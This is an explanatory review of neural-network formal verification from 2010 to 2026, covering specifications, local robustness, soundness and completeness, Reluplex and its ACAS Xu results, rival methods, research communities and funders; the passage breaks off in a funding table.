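# Formal Verification of Neural Networks Since 2017: How the Field Formed and Which Safety Questions It Answers

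## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated region. It grew out of the practice of proving that ordinary programs and hardware circuits work as intended. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces program proofs back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program always stops and always returns the factorial of its input. Turing could do this because "factorial" has a mathematical definition to compare the program against. Engineers train networks for tasks like image recognition because they cannot write down such a definition for "picture of a cat". People who verify networks therefore state one desirable property rather than full correctness, for instance that slightly brightening a photograph must not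 change its label, and run a program that tries to prove it.

### Networks, specifications and counterexamples

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the values that pass through it. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is a function that maps each list of input numbers to one list of output numbers. An image classifier takes pixel brightnesses as inputs, computes a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score.

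The function consists of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Much of the verification literature concentrates on one activation function, the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit):

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call these the active and inactive cases and attribute the difficulty of verification to activation functions such as the ReLU. Without activation functions, the layers would collapse into a single linear formula, which standard methods handle easily. Each ReLU can add a bend to that formula, and even a small network has hundreds of ReLUs.

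A specification is a condition on a region of inputs together with the condition that the outputs must then satisfy. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the input region as X, the set of acceptable outputs as Y and the network as f, so that the claim to prove is:

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y

The definition has hardly changed since, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same pair of conditions. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for a network or to find a counterexample, meaning an input inside X whose output falls outside Y. In Albarghouthi's toy example, the function adds 1 to its input, and the specification requires an output of at most 1 whenever the input is at most 0.1. The input 0.1 produces 1.1, so it is a counterexample and the specification is false. Specifications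 for real uses often have much the same form. One for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away.

### Local robustness, and why testing cannot establish it

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of that input. This distance is the perturbation radius, written ε.

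A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If ε is 0.1, the region X contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. A pixel of brightness 0.5 may therefore take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, independently of the other pixels. The output condition is that the score for 7 exceeds the scores of the nine other digits. Albarghouthi presents this as a specification about brightness, but the region includes copies of the 7 with any pattern of faint speckle, as well as slightly brighter and darker copies. Many authors write ε as a fraction of the 0-to-255 scale on which computers usually store pixels. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, for example, set ε = 8/255 for a picture of a car, which lets each pixel change by about 3% of its range in either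 direction.

A proof of local robustness applies to only one image, so another image of a 7 needs its own proof. Researchers therefore often attempt a proof for every image in a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of those images that the network classifies correctly and for which they have proven local robustness.

Testing means running the network on a sample of images from the region, and no sample comes close to covering it. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be about 10^236 images to try. Instead of drawing images at random, testers usually use projected gradient descent, which starts from an image in the region and repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. If this finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that image, but if it finds nothing, a counterexample may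 still exist.

Verifiers can be tested on counterexamples that attacks tend to miss. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SoundnessBench, a set of problems that the developers of a leading verifier contributed to this yearly contest. Some of its specifications are false by design, with planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding, so a verifier that claims to have proved such a specification is wrong. According to Katz (2018), in *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, a correct proof adds a guarantee for any possible input but takes much more computation.

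### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0 respectively. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves the specification or finds a counterexample.

Soundness matters more for safety than completeness. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true specification, but as *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) points out, any proof it does find holds. An unsound verifier is more dangerous because it may report a false specification as proven. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the input region, searches around the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its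 developer fairly describes such results as high-confidence but unsound, since even a very thorough test can miss a violation.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. Each competition problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A complete verifier that reaches the limit gives no answer, as can also happen with an incomplete verifier.

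### An example with intervals

Liu and colleagues note that approximation is what makes some sound methods incomplete. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see how. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The specification to prove is y ≤ 3.

The method that needs the least computation replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Subtracting an interval means negating both ends, swapping them, and adding the result. Applying a ReLU to an interval means applying it to both ends. Repeating these steps layer by layer, from the inputs to the output, gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron. Computing such limits is called bound propagation, and this is its simplest form.

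| Quantity | Interval result | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

Every row except the last is exact. The true maximum of y is 2, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, because y always equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these can exceed 2. The interval method gives 4 because it adds the largest value of h1 to the largest value of h2. But h1 equals 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 equals 2 only when x2 is −1, so they cannot both equal 2 at once. Intervals do not record how one quantity depends on another. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x and so always outputs 0. For x between 0 and 1, the interval method gives its output a range of [−1, 1].

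The interval method gives an upper bound of 4, which no input reaches, so it can prove y ≤ 5 but not y ≤ 3, even though both are true. For y ≤ 3, it must return "unknown" rather than "violated". Tighter bounds, or splitting the problem into cases, make the proof possible but require more computation. In a deep network, the excess width from one layer carries into the next, and the final interval can be far too wide to prove anything.

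### Five questions behind the word "verified"

Everything so far concerns open-loop verification, which checks whether the outputs of the network alone satisfy a condition for every input in a given set. Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the vehicle or process it controls over time, where each output affects the next input.

This distinction is one reason to ask what someone means when they call a network "verified". The word can mean that any one of five questions has been answered, and answering one does not answer the others.

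A verifier checks whether a network meets its specification. If a sound verifier reports a proof, that network meets the specification throughout the region checked. The remaining doubt is about the verifier itself, which is software and may contain bugs. To catch such bugs, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester gave the competition 100 artificial problems whose correct answers he already knew.

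A proof about a neural network may not hold for the software that runs it. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Liu and colleagues set rounding outside the scope of their survey, but the competition had to deal with it. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's conditions by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers counted as correct. For 2026 the organisers required each counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region and computed its output with one fixed version of one program. They concede that borderline cases might still give different results on another implementation. The problem is larger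 when the verified network is a substitute for the original. The competition's problems on database indexing come from a design in which one network selects which of several others to consult. Verifiers could not easily handle that selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the design, and a proof about the replacement does not apply to the original.

A specification may cover few of the conditions a network meets in use. The proof about the handwritten 7 covers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A drop of ink in the corner changes a few pixels by far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover it, though any person would still read a 7. Other specifications describe a physical disturbance but cover very little of its range. For one set of competition problems about cameras on indoor robots, Ladner and colleagues cite examples that allow movements of up to 0.01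 millimetres and rotations of up to 0.00025 degrees. A working robot shakes its camera much more than that. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think that writing the right specification is harder than proving that a network meets it.

An aircraft can crash even if its network meets every open-loop specification, because a sensor fails or because a series of individually acceptable advisories leads the aircraft into a bad position. Closed-loop proofs address the second danger, but they need a mathematical description of the machine. In one competition benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor drone, that description is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion in two dimensions. The proof is then about the approximation, and how far it applies to the drone depends on how accurate the approximation is.

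The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its architecture and on how much its input may vary, as well as on its size. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Some of the specifications for VGG-16 let only a single pixel vary, and letting all 150,528 input values vary is much harder. Slides from the Stony Brook University seminar *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021) calculate that one precise way of representing the possible values would need about 1.9 terabytes of memory at the first layer, before any analysis of the ReLUs begins. Intervals would need only two numbers per neuron there, or about 26 megabytes, but they lose precision, as the small example shows. The competition also includes two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same general design as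 today's large language models. The proposers cut them down to two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters so that verifiers could handle them, and the resulting networks label only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

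## The papers that started the field, 2010 to 2018

### Three hidden neurons and a robot arm

Size has limited neural-network verification since its first experiments. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) worked with a network that had six inputs, one output and three hidden neurons between them. The network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The tip lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres in every training example, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the predictions would stay in that range for all permitted angles.

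The hidden neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, which solvers could not handle exactly. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with a staircase of boxes and used a solver to check whether the boxed version of the network could leave the range. If it could not, neither could the real network, because the boxes contain the curve. If the solver found an input that took the boxed version out of range, their program ran the real network on that input. If the real network stayed in range, the boxes were too coarse, so the program made them about 9% narrower and tried again.

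The network was unsafe because its prediction went beyond 0.55 metres for some joint angles. The tightest range the program could prove was −0.575 to 0.575, which is 64% wider than intended. Adding the false alarms to the training data and retraining narrowed the provable range to ±0.45. Making the boxes a hundredth of their starting width for more precision increased the time for one check from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

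The paper had little visible effect for several years. A blogger looking for recent work on the subject found it before any other relevant paper in the software-verification literature, and discussed it in a 2016 post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*. The blogger objected that a programmer who needs an output to stay within limits can cut off any value outside them, and that ordinary geometry gives the position of a robot arm without any learning. The blogger also asked what "safe" could mean for a network that sorts pictures into classes, which has no numerical range to stay inside.

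### Adversarial examples supply a specification

In 2013, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, showed that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a correctly classified image could make a network misclassify it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. People often cannot see the change, and other networks often misclassify the same example, even if they have a different design and were trained on different data.

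*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) treated the absence of this weakness as a property to prove. Nobody can fully specify human perception, but a person can say that all the images in a small region around one photograph show the same thing. It is therefore reasonable to require a classifier to give them all the same label. This requirement is called local robustness, and researchers could apply it to any classifier.

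Adversarial examples also gave people a reason to want proofs. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) credits adversarial examples with reviving a line of work that dated from the early 2000s. It also cites 2017 experiments in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such examples.

### How Reluplex works

Katz and colleagues also wanted to help certify an aircraft system. They developed Reluplex at Stanford University and presented it in July 2017 at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), the conference where Pulina and Tacchella had presented their paper seven years earlier.

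These papers started from the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula over numbers true. A researcher checks a network by writing its calculations, the input region and the opposite of the desired output condition as one formula. Any values that make the formula true are a counterexample. If the solver proves that there are none, the network meets the specification.

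ReLUs make verification difficult because each one can be either active or inactive. A solver that treats these cases as ordinary logical alternatives may have to check every combination. With n ReLUs there are 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions about whether an output of two of the aircraft networks could reach a given value, allowing four hours for each question. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The answer to every question was yes, so the comparison measured how quickly each program could find a suitable input, not how quickly it could prove that none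 exists.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a decades-old procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value and repairs faults one at a time, for example by moving a variable back within its permitted limits. Each repair may cause another fault. Simplex stops when no faults remain or when it reaches one it cannot repair, which proves the system has no solution.

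Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. In an example from the paper, a network with one input x has two ReLUs:

in1 = x, out1 = ReLU(in1)
in2 = −x, out2 = ReLU(in2)
y = out1 + out2

In this example, Reluplex checks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0, and each row below shows it repairing the fault listed in the previous row.

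| x | in1 | out1 | in2 | out2 | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from out1 + out2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | out1 differs from ReLU(in1) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | in1 differs from x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | in2 differs from −x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The answer is x = 0.5. In the third row, the first ReLU constraint is violated because ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.5. Reluplex fixes this by raising in1, without having to treat the active and inactive cases separately.

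Repairs alone do not always lead to an answer, so once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It also keeps tightening the limits on the variables. If the lower limit on a ReLU's input rises above 0, the ReLU must be active, and the solver can replace it with a plain equation. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits determined whether each remaining ReLU was active or inactive. When the limits contradict each other, Reluplex traces the contradiction back to the split that caused it and undoes every split made since.

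Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm, including theirs, is fast on every network. Their program's results are not proofs in the strictest sense, because the program uses rounded numbers. Exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 exchange steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10^−6, but the paper states that these precautions do not guarantee soundness.

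### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The networks were an experiment in saving memory. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to turn sensor readings into advice. Its developers worried that certified aircraft hardware could not hold the table, so they trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

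Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Property 3 forbids the network to advise "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone. Property 5 requires "strong right" when an intruder 250 to 400 feet away approaches from the left. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

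| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | proven for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. For the same kind of intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proven for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" for an oncoming intruder directly ahead | 42 | proven for all | 8 hours |
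| 4. Never "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder directly ahead and moving away | 42 | proven for all | 3 hours |
| 5. "Strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 | proven | 5 hours |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" for an intruder far enough away | 1 | proven | 50 hours |
| 7. Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | no answer |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |
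| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder even after "weak right" | 1 | proven | 28 hours |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a far-away intruder | 1 | proven | 6 hours |

Of 171 problems, each pairing one property with one network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5. The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million case splits for the 41 proofs of Property 1, a negligible fraction of 2^300.

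Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable and the specification at fault. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and according to the paper, retraining would fix it. Neither failure revealed an unknown danger, but the proofs covered whole regions of input, which the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not do.

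Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs to one of the networks. The running time rose steeply with the perturbation radius. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. They also tried to show that similar inputs receive similar scores everywhere in the input space. This requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks.

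### Other methods from the same months

Huang and colleagues posted their paper in October 2016, and it also appeared at CAV in 2017. Their tool, DLV, reduces the region around an image to a finite set of points and searches that set exhaustively. The user chooses which changes to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle, and DLV applies them in small steps, first to the image and then to the values in deeper layers. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to check that robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at the layer before.

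The method could handle far larger networks than Reluplex could. Leofante and colleagues mention one with about 1.25 million parameters, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that it works on VGG-16. But the guarantee is weaker. Katz and colleagues object that it depends on the finite points faithfully representing the infinite region, since a misclassified input could lie between two of them. Huang and colleagues answer that digital images have only 256 brightness levels per colour, so nothing lies between adjacent levels. That is true, but checking every level is infeasible, since the handwritten 7 had about 10^236 versions even with only two values per pixel. In practice the method needs larger steps and an assumption that the label does not change unnoticed within a step.

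In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Rüdiger Ehlers kept the region continuous, as Reluplex does, and combined a solver for logical choices with linear approximations of the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input x lies between −2 and 2, its graph is flat from −2 to 0 and then rises to 2. Ehlers drew a straight line between the ends of the graph, enclosing it in a triangle. The triangle is less precise than the graph, since at x = −1 it allows outputs from 0 to 0.5 when the true output is 0. But a linear solver can handle the whole triangle without choosing between the flat and rising parts. According to Leofante and colleagues, Ehlers verified a network of 1,341 nodes.

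In late 2017 Tjeng and Tedrake proposed a mixed-integer encoding, and Xiao joined them for the version published in 2019. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input x, output y and known limits l < 0 < u on x, the encoding adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ x
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth lines force y to equal x. If a is 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. The solver first allows a to be any value from 0 to 1, which gives an easy linear problem. If solving that problem doesn't settle the question, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately and calculates bounds for each case, which is called branch and bound.

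This first step works much better with tight limits. With l = −2 and u = 2, the fractional version allows y to reach 0.5 at x = −1, as Ehlers's triangle does. With l = −1,000 and u = 1,000, it allows y to reach 499.5, which is too loose to help the solver much. Tjeng and his co-authors therefore worked to calculate tight limits before the main search. Katz and colleagues had used one very large constant in place of such limits when they tested Gurobi. Their encoding may therefore explain some of Gurobi's poor results, though they did not run the comparison that would settle this.

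### What the authors hoped for

Industry used neural networks almost entirely in systems with the lowest safety requirements, and Pulina and Tacchella blamed the lack of effective ways to assure safety. Their aim was modest, and the Reluplex paper describes more ambitious plans to verify larger networks, produce proofs that an independent program could check, and combine the method with earlier work on the ACAS X lookup table, which might show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions. That would be a closed-loop guarantee, and the ten properties guarantee far less.

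A year later, the Stanford group and researchers at Intel wrote in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) that practical use would require verifying networks of thousands of neurons or more. They proposed to reach that size partly through specialised solvers and partly by changing the networks. Their early experiments suggested that networks with many narrow layers are easier to verify than those with a few wide ones, and they expected low-precision arithmetic to make verification easier too. They believed that with further work verification "could be successfully applied to many real-world deep learning systems".

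Leofante and colleagues thought the main obstacle was social. They described machine learning and automated reasoning as AI communities "separated at birth", and nearly every verification paper used its own test problems. They asked for shared benchmarks and file formats so that researchers could compare their tools.

### Other disciplines arrive in 2018

The next papers came largely from outside the solver community, and most of the new methods gave up completeness for speed. Gehr and colleagues built AI2 on abstract interpretation, a 1970s theory of how to analyze a program on whole sets of values at once. Pulina and Tacchella had used the same theory for their boxes, but AI2 used more precise shapes and applied them to much larger image classifiers.

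Wong and Kolter came from machine learning and convex optimisation. They calculated a limit on the error any permitted perturbation could cause, and trained the network to make that limit small. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had a similar aim but used semidefinite programming, another branch of optimisation, for networks with one hidden layer. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, encloses each activation function between two straight lines, which extends fast bound propagation from ReLUs to smooth curves.

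### Why 2017?

The survey by Leofante and colleagues lists 17 papers that use automated solvers on neural networks. Four date from 2010 to 2016, eleven from 2017 and two from the first months of 2018. This is a rough count of the early work because it leaves out other approaches. Some of the 2017 papers had circulated earlier, but the jump that year is too large for this to explain it.

The networks had changed more than the solvers. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by modifying GLPK, an existing open-source program for linear problems, so better solvers cannot be the whole explanation. Pulina and Tacchella had to approximate a smooth curve, whereas the ReLU, very widely used by the time of Reluplex, consists of two straight pieces that a linear solver can represent exactly. Kuper and colleagues observe that attempts to verify networks with S-shaped activation functions had scaled far less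 well. Adversarial examples had also given researchers a property worth proving, and ACAS Xu gave them networks that had a serious purpose and only five inputs.

The papers partly support this account. Huang and colleagues and Katz and colleagues both open with adversarial examples, and the Reluplex paper also explains at length why ACAS Xu would need certification. These introductions show the reasons the researchers gave, but they cannot show that the field would have stayed small without any one of these developments. The first of the two papers came three years after the discovery of adversarial examples, which suggests that the discovery was not sufficient by itself.

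Later accounts are also unreliable on some details. The 2016 blog post says that Pulina and Tacchella proved their robot-arm network safe, but their own results show it leaving the intended range. Kuper and colleagues describe the early networks as having fewer than ten neurons, while the Reluplex paper, which also counts a follow-up from 2012, gives 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The network in the 2010 experiment had three hidden nodes. Leofante and colleagues say that Reluplex was applied to a network of 1,800 ReLUs, but each network had 300 in total. They may have multiplied 300 by the six hidden layers. They also call the 2010 paper the first on automated verification of neural networks, because they class a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski as mathematical analysis without an algorithm. That distinction is reasonable, but Pulina and Tacchella, who wrote the 2010 paper, are two of the survey's four authors.

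## Research communities, venues and funders

### Five research traditions

Researchers from five traditions took up neural-network verification, each group bringing a method first developed for another purpose. The table groups some of the best-known teams by their original method, although most of their tools now combine several methods.

| Tradition | Method it brought | Groups and tools |
|---|---|---|
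| SMT solving | Search through logical cases | Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (Reluplex, Marabou); George Mason University (NeuralSAT) |
| Programming languages | Abstract interpretation | ETH Zurich (AI2, ERAN, MN-BaB); CEA List, a French state research institute (PyRAT) |
| Machine learning | Fast bound propagation, training for provable robustness | Carnegie Mellon, UCLA, the University of Illinois and others (α,β-CROWN) |
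| Optimisation | Mixed-integer programs, branch and bound | MIT (MIPVerify); University of Oxford (OVAL) |
| Control | Calculating every state a machine can reach | Vanderbilt University (NNV); Technical University of Munich (CORA); Stony Brook University (nnenum) |

SMT researchers wanted a definite answer, either a proof or a counterexample. Clark Barrett and David Dill, who wrote Reluplex with three others, had helped to develop SMT solving, and they shared CAV's 2021 award for it with 19 others. The field's file format for specifications, VNN-LIB, also came from this tradition and began as a subset of the input language of SMT solvers. Pulina and Tacchella, who had asked for shared formats in 2018, later worked on standardising it.

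Programming-language researchers were used to analysing large programs and accepted some inconclusive answers in return for speed. A group of them at ETH Zurich developed a method called DeepPoly at about the same time as a machine-learning team developed CROWN. The ETH group presented DeepPoly at a programming-languages conference, and the other team presented CROWN at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) includes a statement by the CROWN team that the two methods are mathematically equivalent.

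Some programming-language researchers worry more about how people write specifications than about how fast a verifier runs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticised the version of VNN-LIB then in use. A specification could refer to only one network, and a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The format also lacked a formal grammar, and Ladner and colleagues confirm that tools accepted slightly different versions of the format.

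In December 2025, Matthew Daggitt, one of the critics, announced a second version on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. The new version has a formal grammar and can describe several networks at once. All the problem sets in the main track of the 2026 competition were available in this format.

Machine-learning researchers wanted classifiers that resist adversarial examples, so they cared about large networks, speed and training. They ran bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). Cordeiro and colleagues say this work developed in parallel with that of the verification researchers, and point out that a network's training objective may differ from the property a verifier later checks.

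Even the definition of robustness varies. Cordeiro and colleagues require a small change in the input to cause only a small change in the output scores. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, require the label to stay the same, which is the definition of local robustness used here. A network can satisfy either definition and violate the other. If a classifier scores "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, moving each score by just 0.02 can change the label. If the scores instead move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the label stays the same despite the large change.

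Optimisation researchers had spent decades on mixed-integer problems like those that ReLU networks pose, and many verifiers rely on commercial solvers from this field. In 2022, six of the 11 competition entrants listed a licence for one, usually Gurobi. By 2026 only three of 13 did, and one of those licences was optional. Faster bound propagation on GPUs has probably replaced some use of these solvers, though the mix of entrants also changed.

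Control researchers study machines whose behaviour changes over time. Many of them work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a thermostat turning on a heater. They start with a set of possible states and calculate a larger set that contains every state the machine could reach. Matthias Althoff described CORA, a program that does this, in 2015, before the surge in neural network papers. Researchers can apply the same method to a network layer by layer, or to a network and the machine it controls over many steps.

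Control researchers have the most direct interest in closed-loop guarantees. They run a separate friendly competition for closed-loop problems, which five tools, including CORA and NNV, entered in 2025. They have also adapted some of their problems to suit ordinary verifiers. For the cersyve benchmark, researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon took nine control tasks and, for each one, combined the system's dynamics, the controller and the safety conditions into a single network. A verifier must check the whole range of states, whereas most benchmarks cover only small regions around known inputs.

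By 2022 developers were using methods from outside the traditions they came from. Marabou used abstract interpretation and convex optimisation, while α,β-CROWN used branch and bound and, for small networks, mixed-integer programs. Cordeiro and colleagues say the annual competition played an important role in bringing the community together. Four of the 11 authors were also among the organisers of the 2026 competition, so they have an interest in this claim, but the mixture of methods in the entrants' own descriptions supports it.

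### From workshops to a symposium

Researchers in the field first met at workshops attached to larger conferences. Barrett opened *vnn-list* on 15 April 2019, and the next day Guy Katz used it to invite papers for the second workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS). The list was never busy, with 27 conversations by February 2026, 11 of them about the competition. The competition began in 2020 at a different workshop, Verification of Neural Networks, and by 2022 it had moved to FoMLAS, which met alongside CAV. Brix and colleagues valued the workshop as a place where entrants could meet in person.

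The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted workshops on formal verification in 2022 and 2023. They introduced verification to an audience that might never attend CAV. Some of the papers presented there led to competition problems on database indexing and the cameras of indoor robots.

FoMLAS and another workshop, Wolverine, then merged into the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which first met in 2024. When the organisers invited papers for the 2025 meeting, they called it the eighth edition, continuing the count from FoMLAS, which held its sixth workshop in 2023. Springer titled the proceedings "Second International Symposium", counting only the meetings held under the name SAIV.

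People in the field number these meetings in two ways. In *Preface*, Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) introduce the 2025 meeting as the eighth, although it is numbered the second in the title of the book. Ladner and colleagues call the 2026 meeting the third, but it is listed as the ninth in one of their references.

SAIV covers more than neural-network verification. The organisers of SAIV (2026) also invited work on combining deep learning with symbolic algorithms and on using data to verify other kinds of system. The meeting took place in Lisbon on the two days before CAV and again hosted the competition.

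SAIV also publishes six- or seven-page papers in which competition entrants describe their tools. Maintaining a verifier takes a lot of programming that may not produce a new theorem or algorithm, and these papers give its developers something other researchers can cite. Much of the main research still appears elsewhere, and a researcher who follows only one conference will miss much of the field. The CROWN team has published mostly at machine-learning conferences, while NNV's developers presented their tool at CAV in 2020 and 2023.

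### The 2024 CAV Award and the size of the field

In 2024 the CAV conference gave its annual award to Barrett, Dill, Kyle Julian, Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer for Reluplex. They split the $10,000 prize equally. CAV's rules exclude work less than five years old, so Reluplex, presented in 2017, had been eligible only since 2022. Recognition can take much longer; the 2022 award honoured 1997 work on predicate abstraction, a method for simplifying programs before checking them.

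According to the award citation, Reluplex "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks". The ACAS Xu networks were experimental, so "real-world" somewhat overstates their status. The award shows that one of the main verification conferences had come to treat neural networks as part of its subject, but it is little evidence of how machine-learning researchers or aircraft engineers regard the method.

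Estimates of the field's size are rough. Brix and colleagues write that "dozens of papers" on neural-network verification appear every year but don't explain how they counted. The survey by Leofante and colleagues includes 11 papers from 2017, but it covered only automated solvers, so that count is not a fair baseline for measuring growth. The competition is also a poor guide to the number of active researchers. Brix and colleagues found that more teams registered each year but a growing share never submitted a tool, perhaps because supporting all the required formats and problem types took too much work.

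### Who paid for the research

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation, and the chip company Intel funded the work on Reluplex with grants. The reports on the annual competition list later funders, but the acknowledgements in these reports cover the organisers' research as well as the cost of the competition. A listed grant may therefore not have paid for the competition or the tools entered in it.

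| Funder | Acknowledged in 2022 | Acknowledged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Three research awards and three contracts for a summer fellowship programme | The same six |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Five grants | Five grants, two of them also listed in 2022 |
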